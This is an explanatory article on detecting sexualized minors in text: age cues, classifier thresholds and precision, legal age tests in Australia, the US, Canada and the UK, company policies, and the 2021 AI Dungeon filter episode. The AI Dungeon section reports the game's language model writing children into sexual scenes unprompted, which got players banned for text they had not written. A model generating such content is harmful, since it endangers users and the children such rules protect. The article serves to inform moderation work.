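# How text moderation detects sexualized minors: childlike cues, false positives and misses

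## What text moderation looks for, and whose age matters

Text moderation means checking written material against a set of rules and deciding what to do with whatever breaks them. Social networks, messaging services and chatbot companies do it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both forbid users to sexualize anyone under 18. A moderator applying that rule to a photograph can look at a face and a body, but a moderator reading a story or a chat message has only the text, which often doesn't include anyone's age.

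Moderators and programs rely on cues. A cue is a feature of a text, such as a stated age or a form of address, that they treat as evidence that a person in it is a child. Some cues are much stronger than others, but all of them also appear in lawful writing by and about adults. For example, many women call their fathers "Daddy", and many adults own a teddy bear. Relying on cues too readily leads to innocent people being accused of something very serious, while discounting them lets through sexual content about children.

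### Why text is a separate problem

Hash matching, one of the main tools against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), turns an image into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known images. The program doesn't interpret what the picture shows, because somebody has already identified the images in the database. In *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026), the British regulator Ofcom recommends the same technique against intimate images shared without consent. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach explain in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) why the kind of hash matters. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes. A perceptual hash records features that a viewer would notice, such as corners and shapes, so a resized copy still matches.

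The method can also work on copied text, but a private message or a paragraph that a chatbot has just written usually has no earlier version to match. The alternative, which Gorwa and colleagues call classification, is to put new material into a category by its features. Early systems did this with lists of forbidden words, which go out of date and block words that are harmless in context. Later ones learn statistical patterns from texts that people have labelled, but they still have to infer what a text means from its words.

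OpenAI's 2026 developer documentation separates general moderation from dedicated CSAM detection. *CSAM guidance* recommends hash matching for known images and videos, and specialized classifiers for uncatalogued abuse material. It also mentions OpenAI's free moderation service, which scores content in thirteen categories, including sexual/minors, but warns that the service "isn't a substitute for dedicated CSAM detection". The sexual/minors category covers text only. According to *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to the service, a picture submitted without text receives a score of 0 in every text-only category. A developer could easily mistake that zero for a clean result, when it means that the service did not check the picture for that category.

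### Four people whose age may be in question

In the message "I can't stay up, I have a Year 8 spelling test in the morning", the age cue is about the author, who is probably twelve or thirteen. In "Well done on your spelling test, sweetheart, Grandma is so proud", the cue is about the person addressed, and the author is presumably much older. A parent who writes "my son is six and won't touch vegetables" is describing a real third person. A request for a bedtime story about Pip, a ten-year-old who finds a dragon's egg, introduces a fictional character.

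All of these examples involve a child, but only the first gives any reason to think a child is typing, and even that line could come from a novelist's draft.

Systems that estimate a user's age can confuse the author with the subject matter. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics a user talks about among the possible signals, along with others such as the time of day and the age of the account. A secondary-school teacher and a secondary-school pupil may discuss the same topics. OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction is not perfect, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported in 2026 that some adults had been given the version for teenagers. TechRadar suggested that questions on teen-related subjects might be one reason, but this is a guess about an opaque system, and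 neither source gives an error rate.

The age of the person addressed matters most in grooming, where an adult wins a child's trust to abuse the child. An adult's friendly message can be harmless or alarming depending on who receives it, and the message itself may contain no cue. Tuzhykov (2026) ran into this problem when preparing test data for *SITO*, a commissioned audit of a commercial text-safety service. In the 77 test conversations with a child speaker, Tuzhykov labelled that speaker "unknown" before submitting them, because the label "child" would have revealed to the system that a minor was present and no other field did. A platform that holds users' dates of birth may be able to identify a minor when the text gives no sign of age.

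Role-play is harder still because "I" can mean the user or the character. A user who writes "I'm ten and I've lost my dragon" may be ten or may be playing a ten-year-old character. A system that treats the line as a fact about the user may restrict an adult's account, while one that treats it as fiction may miss a child's disclosure of their age. The categories that safety systems use don't always help, since many describe content without identifying who is speaking. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) tabulates existing category schemes and codes the sexual-content categories of two benchmarks, AILuminate and MinorBench, as describing the model's output, with no particular agent specified.

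### Four kinds of text

Moderation also depends on how the text treats the person whose age is in question. Four kinds of text matter here, and they share a lot of vocabulary.

**Sexual content about a real child** includes messages in which people trade abuse material, describe harming a child or threaten to release a child's intimate pictures (sextortion). A real victim may exist, and may be in danger now. Much of the specialized software is designed to detect this kind of content. *Introducing Safer Predict*, a product page from Thorn, an American non-profit that builds child-safety tools, lists sextortion, the exchange of abuse material and access to children offline as the subjects of the messages used to train Thorn's text models. Training on the behaviour of offenders and victims doesn't necessarily enable a model to judge the age of a character in a novel.

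Text moderation looks for fiction that sexualizes a child, even if no real child appears in it. Company rules cover such writing separately from the law. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* bans sexualizing minors "in any context, including fiction or roleplay", and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes banning accounts whose owners tried to obtain such stories. The age that matters is the character's. A reader judges it from the stated age, if the text gives one, and from the portrayal, which is the impression of the character's age that the whole text leaves.

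In age play, which may or may not be sexual, consenting adults role-play and at least one of them takes the part of a younger person. The text can be full of childlike cues even though every participant is an adult, because producing those cues is the point of the game. OpenAI defines sexual/minors as sexual content that includes "an individual who is under 18 years old", which leaves open whether a part played by an adult counts as such an individual. When the partner is a chatbot, the case is closer to fiction, since there is no second adult, only a character that the user and the model write together.

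Text moderation can wrongly flag non-sexual writing about children or abuse. Parents ask about nappy rash and puberty, teachers plan sex education, survivors describe what happened to them, and newspapers report trials. These texts may name a child's age and a sexual act in the same sentence, and a program that only looks for the two together will flag them. Some written definitions try to prevent this. OpenAI excludes sex education and wellness from its general "sexual" category, and *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, instructs the classifier to establish whether a text describes, encourages or enables an act or "just mentions it". This distinction helps with news reports, but it helps less with a survivor's memoir, which does describe the act.

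Other labels deliberately cover several kinds of text. Hive's *CSE Text Classifier API* documents a commercial tool, built with Thorn, in which one label covers both fantasies about child sexual abuse and outrage at it. The sextortion label covers offenders, victims and people who report the crime on someone else's behalf. The has_minor label means only that the text unambiguously refers to a minor, so the example about the boy who won't eat vegetables would qualify. Such breadth can be useful because a moderator may need to see a victim's plea as urgently as an offender's threat. But a flag from one of these labels indicates only a text's subject, not whether its author did anything wrong.

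Anyone testing a classifier must therefore first decide what it should flag. In an audit that used synthetic messages about fraud and bullying, Tuzhykov labeled each message by whether a moderator ought to see it. By that standard, a message from a victim disclosing ongoing harm should be flagged, even though the victim has broken no rule, while a message from a victim recounting something long over should not. If the standard is instead whether a message breaks the rules, the first message should not be flagged either, and the same classifier gets a different score.

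### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A moderation classifier is a model that scores a text for each forbidden category. In OpenAI's service, scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means greater confidence that the text belongs in the category. The system flags a text if its score is above a set threshold. There are four possible outcomes, because a text may or may not break the rule and the system may or may not flag it. The table uses invented numbers for 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 break the rule.

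| | Text breaks the rule | Text does not break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **System flags it** | Correct flag: 900 | False positive: 1,980 |
| **System does not flag it** | Miss (false negative): 100 | Correct pass: 97,020 |

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of general moderation models, reports two errors on a collection of texts about minority groups. In one, a model flagged a person's harmless statement about themselves, which contained the sort of word that the model associated with harm. In the other, a model passed a statement calling for the exclusion of disabled children from state schools, apparently because it contained no slur.

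Four measures can be calculated from the table. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking texts that the system flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that break the rule, here 900 of 2,880, or about 31%. The *base rate* is the share of all texts that break the rule, here 1%.

Many people find the precision figure surprisingly low. The classifier catches nine in ten violations and errs on only one harmless text in fifty, and still more than two thirds of its flags are wrong, because there are so many more harmless texts to err on. The general relation is:

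precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The same classifier's precision falls to about 4% when one text in a thousand breaks the rule, but would be about 98% on a test set where half do. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without the base rate. One fraud detector in Tuzhykov's audit had a precision of 95.7% on a balanced English test set. Its measured recall and false-positive rate imply a precision of roughly 18% when one message in a hundred is harmful, and the audit's cautious lower bound for that rate is 8.3%.

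Raising the threshold usually increases precision and reduces recall, and lowering it does the reverse. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing whether to tolerate more false positives or more misses, even if they don't realize it. A good classifier can still perform badly if the threshold is poorly chosen. In the same audit, the risk score for gambling harm ranked every harmful English message above every harmless one, but the service's rule for recommending action still missed 14.4% of the harmful ones.

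### Where detection sits in an AI product

Forbidden text can be caught at several points in a chatbot, starting with the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to refuse requests that sexualize minors. The model decides whether to refuse as it writes its reply, based on the conversation so far. It produces text rather than a score, so an operator has no threshold to adjust.

A separate classifier can then check what the user wrote, what the model wrote, or both. OpenAI's service returns scores for each side. It doesn't stop the model from generating text, so the developer has to check the scores before showing the text to anyone. OpenAI asks developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block. One reason is that a model's refusal may mention the forbidden subject, and the classifier may then flag the refusal. OpenAI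 also expects to keep replacing the model behind the classifier, so developers may need to retune their thresholds.

OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy proposals, recommends that human reviewers examine flagged cases as the last step before a provider reports anyone. It claims that this review reduces false positives but gives no figures. For reports about chat messages that may involve the enticement of a child, it asks providers to include enough of the conversation to establish the meaning. That seems right, because it is easy to mistake whom a single line about a lost dragon refers to without the lines around it.

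Review of this kind can correct false positives but not misses. OpenAI's experts look at a conversation only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse, so they can clear a novelist or a worried parent, but they don't receive texts that the classifier missed. Another user may still report such a text, but a private conversation with a chatbot usually has no other user.

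## How laws and company rules decide that a character is a child

Even with the whole conversation on screen, a reviewer needs a rule for deciding whether a character counts as a child. Legislatures have written several such rules, mostly with photographs in mind, and they can give different answers for the same character. New South Wales, Australia, combines three of them in its *Crimes Act 1900*, under which child abuse material can concern a person who "is, appears to be or is implied to be, a child".

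### Fact, appearance and implication

To decide whether a real person is a child, a court can look for their date of birth. The closest equivalent for a fictional character is the age stated in the text, because the character has only the details the author wrote. If the author doesn't state an age, there may be no fact about whether the character is a child.

Whether someone *appears to be* a child depends on the impression they make. A 23-year-old, for example, may appear to be 17. Readers can't see a character in a story, so they form their impression from how the text portrays the character.

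Whether someone *is implied to be* a child depends on what a reader can infer. The writer with the Year 8 spelling test doesn't state an age or describe a face, but the school year implies an age.

Theatres often cast a grown woman as Peter Pan. She may not look like a child, but the play implies throughout that Peter is a boy. Anyone who asks whether "the person on stage" is a child has to decide first whether they mean the performer or the part. Age play raises the same problem, except that the performers may be typing, with no visible bodies.

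The tests give the most sharply different results when a text states an adult age for a character but portrays a child. Under the fact test, the character is not a child if one accepts the stated age. Under the appearance test, the character is a child. The implication test could go either way. One can argue that an express statement of age leaves no room for a contrary implication, since there is no outside record against which to check a fictional character's age. One can also argue that implications come from the whole text, so a stated age can't outweigh everything around it, just as readers often disbelieve an unreliable narrator. The second argument seems stronger when nearly every other detail contradicts the stated age, and much weaker when the supposedly childlike details are things that many adults do or own.

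### New South Wales and federal Australian law

The New South Wales definition covers material that "depicts or describes" a person, so text alone can qualify. It comes from the NSW Parliament's *Crimes Amendment (Child Pornography and Abuse Material) Act 2010* and covers descriptions of a child as a victim of torture or cruelty as well as sexual content.

Under NSW law, a text that meets one of the age tests is illegal only if reasonable persons would also regard it as offensive in all the circumstances. A court considers generally accepted standards of morality and decency, any literary, artistic or educational merit, any journalistic merit as a record of something of public interest, and the general character of the material, including whether it is medical or legal. A survivor's memoir or a trial report may therefore describe the abuse of a real child and still fall outside the definition.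 But the court weighs these factors and doesn't treat them as exemptions, so a novelist can't escape liability simply by showing that the book has some merit.

The age limit is lower than many people expect. NSW Public Defenders' *State child abuse material offences statutory provisions*, a table of the legislation and its amendments, records that section 91FA defines a child as someone under 16. The case summary in LEAP's *Jimenez v R*, from a legal-software company, gives the same limit for the state offence and 18 for the federal one. According to the summary, the magistrate, the prosecutor and the defendant's own solicitor had all worked from 18, and in 2017 the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction. (Police used this state law to charge the author Lauren Tesolin-Mastrosa, as Mondaq's *What is the meaning of child abuse material* notes.)

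The federal definition uses different tests for images and text. According to Mondaq's *The Commonwealth offence of possessing, controlling, producing or supplying child abuse material*, a person whom material *depicts* must be, or appear to be, under 18, while a person whom it *describes* must be, or be implied to be, under 18. This division is sensible, since people look at pictures and draw inferences from prose, but it makes the dispute about implication matter more. If a text says a character is an adult but portrays them as a child, a New South Wales prosecutor can rely on appearance. A federal prosecutor can't, at least on the plain wording, and would have to persuade the court that the text implies an age it expressly denies.

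The gap between 16 and 18 matters for characters without a stated age. A reader can usually tell a seven-year-old character from a thirty-year-old one, but telling 15 from 17 by dialogue alone is harder, and I doubt that any general rule about vocabulary or behaviour could do it.

### The United States: obscenity without an age test

American constitutional law starts from the harm done to real children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of real children even when the images weren't legally obscene, because making them involves abuse. The Court left written descriptions protected by the First Amendment unless they were obscene. It also suggested that a producer with a serious artistic purpose could cast an adult who looked younger.

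Congress went further in 1996 and banned any visual depiction that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, as well as material promoted in a way that suggested it showed a minor. The Supreme Court struck down both provisions in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government had argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, that such images whetted abusers' appetites, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a realistic image showed a real child. The Court replied that the state can't ban speech merely because someone might misuse it or it might encourage crime at some indefinite later time. On the problem of proof, it held that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. The majority also worried about films in which adults play teenagers, and mentioned *Romeo and Juliet*.

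For text, prosecutors have to rely on obscenity law. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if (1) the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex; (2) it presents sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and (3) as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Kaplan v. California*, decided the same day, that words alone can be obscene. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld convictions that rested partly on emails describing the sexual abuse of fictional children.

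None of the *Miller* questions requires a finding about a character's age. A jury may well find a text more offensive because the character seems to be a child, but it doesn't have to decide whether a stated age of 22 is believable. The test is uncertain in other ways, because community standards vary and nobody can calculate literary value from a list of cues.

### Canada: imaginary people are people

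Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) addresses writing more directly. It covers written material that "advocates or counsels" sexual activity with a person under 18 that would be an offence, as well as writing whose dominant characteristic is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose. The maximum sentence for making or distributing the material is 14 years for both photographs and prose.

In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that "person" in the country's child pornography law includes imaginary people. Sharpe, whose collection included stories he had written, had challenged the ban on possession. The Court upheld the ban but read in two exceptions, one of which protects written or visual material that someone creates alone and keeps strictly for private use. It also held that material "advocates or counsels" an offence only if, viewed objectively, it actively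 encourages it, so describing a crime isn't enough. When the case went back to trial in 2002, the judge acquitted Sharpe over the stories.

Parliament widened the definition in 2005 by adding the paragraph on writing whose dominant characteristic is sexual description. In 2020, a Quebec judge ruled that paragraph unconstitutional and acquitted the novelist Yvan Godbout, whose horror novel contained a scene of child abuse. The paragraph remains in the published Code. A defence protects acts with a legitimate purpose related to justice, science, medicine, education or art, if they pose no undue risk of harm to people under 18.

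Canada's Parliament used the words "is or is depicted as being" under 18 for visual material, but only "a person under the age of eighteen years" in the paragraphs on writing. This wording alone doesn't settle whether a character whose stated age is 18 or over can count as a child. A defendant could argue that Parliament left out the broader phrase deliberately, so the character remains an adult however the author portrays her. A prosecutor could reply that an imaginary person has no age outside the text, so a court must read all of it.

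### The United Kingdom: detailed tests for images, a different one for prose

British law has no direct counterpart to the New South Wales definition for prose fiction. Under the regulator Ofcom's *Illegal content judgements guidance*, an online service without hard evidence of age should treat the subject of an image as a child if a reasonable person would assume so from their appearance. Captions and comments count as context. For a computer-generated image that looks like a photograph, the service should go by the predominant impression, even if some physical characteristics are an adult's.

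When a person's age is unclear from their appearance, Ofcom lets services use age checks, account information, or a report from the person pictured. None of these is available for a fictional character, so a moderator has to judge the character's age from the story alone.

For text, Ofcom directs services to two other offences: possessing any item that contains advice on abusing children sexually, and publishing an obscene article that encourages child sexual offences. A chat message to one person can be such an article. An article is obscene if, taken as a whole, it tends to deprave and corrupt its likely readers. The law allows a defence for work in the interests of literature, art or learning, but Ofcom considers it very unlikely to succeed for material that encourages abuse. The central issue is therefore what the text encourages, and Ofcom's chapter on abuse material contains no separate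 test for the age of a character in prose.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* addresses adults who play children, but only in images. Section 107 makes it an offence to possess or publish a realistic pornographic image if a reasonable person would think that the people in it are real and that at least one of them "is, or is pretending to be, under 16". The reasonable person takes into account any sound or information associated with the image, so a title or caption can indicate that someone is pretending to be under 16.

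Unusually, a performer doesn't count as pretending under the section if it is "fanciful" that they are actually under 16 in the way pretended. The section presumably wouldn't cover a visibly middle-aged man who says he is nine. This limit works because viewers can compare the claim with the performer's body, which readers of prose can't do because the author decides what a character's body is like.

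People who took part themselves also have a defence if nobody was under 16, the act involved no non-consensual harm, and they shared the image only with the other participant. The maximum sentence is three years for possession and five for publication. Section 107 was not yet in force in the August 2026 copy of the Act. A companion offence in section 106 covers images of sex between people who are, or pretend to be, close relatives. For step-relations and foster relations, it applies only if at least one of them is, or pretends to be, under 18.

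More of this law may soon apply to chatbots. When the Act passed, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that the government would be able to bring AI chatbots under the illegal-content rules.

### What companies' written rules cover

A company can forbid text that no law bans, and company rules are usually much shorter than statutes. Most set the age limit at 18 and leave out the conditions that narrow the criminal law, such as offensiveness or literary merit. A short rule is easier to remember but leaves more for a reviewer or a model to work out.

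To support its ban on sexualizing minors, OpenAI's developer guidance makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with applicable law. Developers may therefore have to consider a local definition of a minor as well as OpenAI's. The company's October 2025 usage policies add a ban on "underage" sexual or violent role-play, where "underage" could describe the user, the character, or both.

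The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, explicitly prohibit sexual content involving minors in stories as well as in factual writing.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 and its guidance for developers both cover fiction and role-play. The policy separately bans erotic chats, so a sexual age-play conversation breaks it whichever age test one applies. The company's constitution, a 2026 statement of the values and conduct it wants from Claude, makes generating child sexual abuse material one of a few absolute prohibitions, but the prohibition doesn't define a child. The system prompts that Anthropic published for its Claude 4 models in 2025, which are standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation, define a minor as anyone under 18, or anyone older whom the law of their region defines as a minor. The age limit can therefore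 be above 18, whereas the limit in the New South Wales offence is 16.

The prompts that xAI published for its Grok models in late 2025 prohibit child sexual abuse material, "including any fictional depictions", but do not generally restrict sexual content about adults. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, has a broad hazard category for child sexual abuse. The version that Meta adopted for its Llama Guard 3 classifier covers responses that contain, describe, enable, encourage or endorse the sexual abuse of children.

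| Written rule | Fiction | Portrayal that contradicts a stated age | Role-play between adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI developer guidance | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI usage policies, 2025 | Names role-play | Silent | Bans "underage" role-play without defining it |
| OpenAI Model Spec, 2025 | Covered | Silent | Silent on age play |
| Anthropic usage policy, 2025 | Covered | Silent | Bans erotic chats in general |
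| Anthropic constitution, 2026 (the absolute prohibition) | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Anthropic system prompts, 2025 | Covers creative content | Silent | Silent |
| xAI published prompts, 2025 | Covered | Silent | Silent on age play |
| MLCommons category, as Meta adopted it | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Content isn't necessarily allowed just because a public rule doesn't mention it. A model may refuse more than the rule requires, and companies write longer instructions for the people who label training data, as OpenAI did in 2022. But an outsider checking whether a particular flag was correct has only the published wording, which gives almost no guidance on portrayal.

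Companies that sell moderation tools have to turn such rules into classifier outputs. Hive's *Text Moderation* grades sexual content on four levels but treats child exploitation as a yes-or-no class, where the top score means only that the content is present. A yes-or-no output can't show a moderator that a character's stated age conflicts with how the character is portrayed.

### The same tests applied to three characters

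Marta is 34, runs a print shop and behaves like other adults. Bea is 22 according to the text, but she talks, reasons and plays like a six-year-old. Robin has no stated age. The table assumes that each character appears in a written text that meets the rule's other conditions. The entries for particular countries are based on the wording of the law and don't predict how a court would rule.

| Test or rule | Marta | Bea | Robin |
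|---|---|---|---|
| Is a child | No | No, if the stated age is decisive | Unknown |
| Appears to be a child | No | Yes | Depends on the portrayal |
| Is implied to be a child | No | Disputed | Depends on details such as a school year |
| New South Wales | Outside the definition | Can qualify through appearance | Can qualify if the text suggests an age under 16 |
| Australian federal law | Outside the definition | Depends on whether an implication can override the stated age | Can qualify if the text implies an age under 18 |
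| Canada | Outside the definition | Depends on whether the stated age is decisive | Depends on the age a court infers from the text |
| United States | Obscenity test, with no finding on age | Obscenity test, with no finding on age | Obscenity test, with no finding on age |
| United Kingdom | No encouragement of child abuse to find | Depends on what the text encourages | Depends on what the text encourages |
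| Company rules with a limit of 18 | Outside the child-safety rule | Published wording doesn't settle it | Published wording doesn't settle it |

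## Stated ages and the AI Dungeon filter of 2021

Robin would be much easier to classify if the text gave an age. "Robin is nine" answers the question for most rules that ask about age, and a program can search for those three words. The rules usually set an age limit, so applying them looks like simple arithmetic. A stated age is probably the strongest cue when the sentence is understood correctly, but programs often misread it. In 2021, a small game company called Latitude made a hurried attempt to detect such cues, and it went badly.

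### From a number to a person's age

Before a system can use a stated age, it has to find the number, identify it as an age, link it to the right person, work out when it applies, and establish that this person is in the sexual part of the text. People do this without noticing, so they can easily underestimate how difficult it is.

Writers give ages in many forms, some without digits, so a simple search will miss some of them. A careless search for "12 years old" also matches the end of "112 years old", so it would flag a tribute to a 112-year-old woman as text about a twelve-year-old.

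Many small numbers aren't ages. Two colleagues comparing boarding passes might say "I'm 14 and you're 15" to mean their rows on a plane. People give their ages in the same way, so only the boarding passes show that these numbers are rows.

An age may belong to something other than a person. A program can correctly recognize the age in "a twelve-year-old whisky" and still be wrong to conclude that a child is present. Sentences about several people are harder. In "Priya told Dan that her sister was nine", the age belongs to the sister, who may not be there with Priya and Dan. In "When Helen met Laura, she was sixteen", even a careful reader can't tell who was sixteen without more context.

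A stated age may also be out of date. Someone who writes "I was seven when my grandmother taught me to swim" may now be seventy. A novel can follow a woman from age nine to forty, and the age that matters in any scene is her age at that point, which the author may not have mentioned for several chapters.

Finally, a filter can identify a child's age correctly and still flag a story wrongly. Suppose a couple in a story leave their six-year-old with her grandmother and drive to a hotel for their anniversary, and the hotel scene is sexual. The child is in another house during that scene, but a system that scores the story as one block can easily flag it.

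Small error rates add up over five steps. If a system got each step right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all five right only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. (The 95% is invented, and not every misreading produces a wrong flag.) A simpler method skips most of the steps and looks for a low number near a sexual word. This takes much less work, but it doesn't prevent wrong flags on the whisky, the memory or the couple at the hotel.

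### What OpenAI found

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched it in December 2019, and according to Utah Business it had more than a million players within two months. In July 2020 Latitude added a more powerful commercial model from OpenAI. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI required most customers, but not Latitude, to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content.

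Many players used the game to write erotica. One player, who had posted online about a security flaw that exposed every story, told WIRED that he had analysed 188,000 adventures and found words suggesting sexually explicit content in 31% of them. A word count is a crude measure, and Latitude declined to give its own figures. If the estimate is roughly right, a check for sexual content would have ruled out fewer innocent stories than on a platform with less erotica, so any filter would have depended more on reading ages correctly.

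From the game's early months, players had noticed that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. OpenAI says a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some players were typing words that led the game to generate such stories. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, "but not this one". He was referring to the decision whether to allow the stories, and recognizing them turned out to be much harder.

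In *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to players, Latitude gives a different account of how this began. The company says it became aware in early 2021 that players were publishing these stories, and that it started the discussions with OpenAI itself. The two accounts may partly concern different stories, since Latitude mentions published ones and OpenAI's monitoring presumably covered private play as well. Latitude also says that OpenAI then changed its content policy and let it choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's. Latitude built its own. According to the company, OpenAI's filter would have blocked much of the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games.

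### The filter of April 2021

Latitude switched on what it called a test system on 26 April without telling players, some of whom began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say". Its blog post explaining the move the next day, as quoted by Utah Business, covered sexual or suggestive content involving minors, and fantasy content that sexualizes minors "or those who appear to be minors". The policy therefore applied to apparent age as well as actual age, and a filter cannot judge apparent age from numbers alone.

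Players soon posted examples of the filter's mistakes. WIRED, the technology site TechSpot and VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* collected some of them. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, confirmed two to VICE, and the company later admitted other errors. The remaining examples depend on what players said or posted.

| Reported event | Who reported it | Latitude's response |
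|---|---|---|
| A warning after a mention of an "8-year-old laptop" | Players, in WIRED | No specific confirmation |
| A flag on a non-sexual question about a "British boy" in a green jacket | A Reddit user, in TechSpot | No specific confirmation |
| A flag on a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, just after a swear word | A player, in VICE | Walton confirmed an error |
| A mother's children barred from her story, even when she hugged them goodbye before work | The same player, in VICE | Walton confirmed an error |
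| Stories that the filter should have flagged and didn't | Players' screenshots, in VICE | No specific confirmation |
| Automatic bans of players who shouldn't have been banned | Latitude | Admitted, without a number |
| Bans over text that the game's model had written | Latitude | Admitted, without a number |

The laptop became the best-known example. The filter seems to have missed that the age was the laptop's, but the wording may also have mattered. In TechSpot's version, the player writes "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", and "turn on" also has a sexual meaning. A filter that looked for a child's age near a sexual expression could have found both in that sentence. This is a guess, because Latitude didn't explain how the filter worked. In its apology, Latitude called it "a simple filter solution". Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes a blocklist (a list of forbidden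 terms), but Latitude's announcement described a model that flagged content.

The other examples don't seem to involve a misread number. VICE's description of the ballerina story mentions no age, and the only reference to a child in the flagged question in TechSpot is the word "boy". The mother's scene did include her children, but it wasn't sexual. Perhaps the filter reacted to any child in a story it had already classified as adult, or perhaps it reacted to children in any story.

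Neither Latitude nor any of these outlets published an error rate for the filter. Screen Rant (2021) had the impression that the system mostly worked and that false flags "seem to be the exception", but it gave no figures. Latitude later admitted that players had difficulty creating stories "because of all the false positives", which suggests that errors were more common, but that description could fit a filter that was wrong one time in a hundred or one time in five.

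Players' screenshots can't show how often the filter was wrong. Players had reason to post funny mistakes, such as a flag triggered by a laptop, and to keep quiet about correct flags. Even a low error rate could also produce many complaints. WIRED cites OpenAI's figure of more than 20,000 players a day. If 20,000 players each typed 50 harmless actions, a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless action in a thousand would make 1,000 mistakes a day, enough to fill a forum. To estimate the false-positive rate, Latitude would have had to check a random sample of harmless text and count the wrong flags. It would also have had to look for rule-breaking stories among those the filter had passed to estimate the misses.

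### Strangers reading private stories

Many players were angrier about the human review than about the false flags. In an announcement quoted by ActuIA, Latitude said it reviewed flagged content to improve the model, enforce its policies and comply with the law. It later clarified on Discord, a chat service, that a moderator would stop reading a story if the flag appeared to be a mistake. If the flag appeared correct, the moderator might look at the player's other stories. Walton told VICE that people looked only at the "very few cases" that violated the terms of service.

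That assurance is hard to reconcile with the false positives. A moderator has to read at least part of a story to discover that it was wrongly flagged, so moderators would also have read stories that broke no rule. Human review normally protects users from a classifier's mistakes, but in AI Dungeon it also made each mistake worse by letting a stranger read the user's story.

Players who objected to the filter generally accepted that Latitude could police what they published. They objected to it policing private fiction, including sexual stories in which every character was an adult. One player told WIRED that the community felt "betrayed". VICE spoke to a survivor of child sexual abuse who valued the game as a therapeutic tool because a player can pause or edit a scene. If the filter had flagged a survivor's story, a moderator might have had to read private writing that VICE compared to a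 diary.

The game's rating on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, had fallen to 2.6 about three weeks after the filter launched, according to Utah Business. A rival called NovelAI, which hadn't yet released an early test version, gained more than 6,000 members on its Discord server within days.

### Latitude's own account

In its apology, Latitude blames the filter's poor quality on the short deadline and says the risk of being shut down was real. It also admits that some of its choices made the errors more harmful. The first version banned players automatically, without anyone checking the flag first, and some of those bans were wrong. Latitude also admits that it didn't explain to players what was happening and why.

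Players discovered unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune its model (train an existing model further for a particular purpose). Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but says it then found that OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe data. The game therefore continued to produce forbidden content in players' stories, and some players lost their accounts over passages they hadn't written. Screen Rant also cited players who said the game had turned harmless scenes with child characters sexual without prompting.

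This problem lies outside the five steps. A system could read the age correctly, find the right character and establish that the passage sexualizes a child, and still punish the wrong author. When a person and a model write a story together, whoever decides on a penalty also needs a record of who wrote each line.

### The change of August 2021

By May, OpenAI was requiring Latitude to use OpenAI's filtering technology, a spokesperson told WIRED. In a mid-August announcement quoted by Techdirt, Latitude said the game would no longer block players whose input triggered OpenAI's filter. Instead, it would send the request to one of Latitude's own models, which could continue the story with no filtering beyond Latitude's content policies. Latitude warned that responses to these requests would be slower. The same month, Latitude stopped manually moderating players' stories.

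Latitude expected fewer incorrect flags as a result. That is plausible, but nothing in the announcement suggests that any program had become better at telling a laptop's age from a child's. Latitude had mostly changed what happened after OpenAI's filter flagged something, which was a great improvement for players with innocent stories.

### What the company describes today

Latitude now puts most of the restrictions on the model and few on the player. According to Latitude's *What triggers the AI filter?*, the only intended trigger is content "suggesting, promoting, or glorifying sexual exploitation of children". *How does content moderation work?* promises no flags, suspensions or bans in private single-player games. The game generates several possible continuations for each input. If one fails the filter, the game can deliver another, so a player may never notice a false positive. The player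 sees a message only when no continuation passes.

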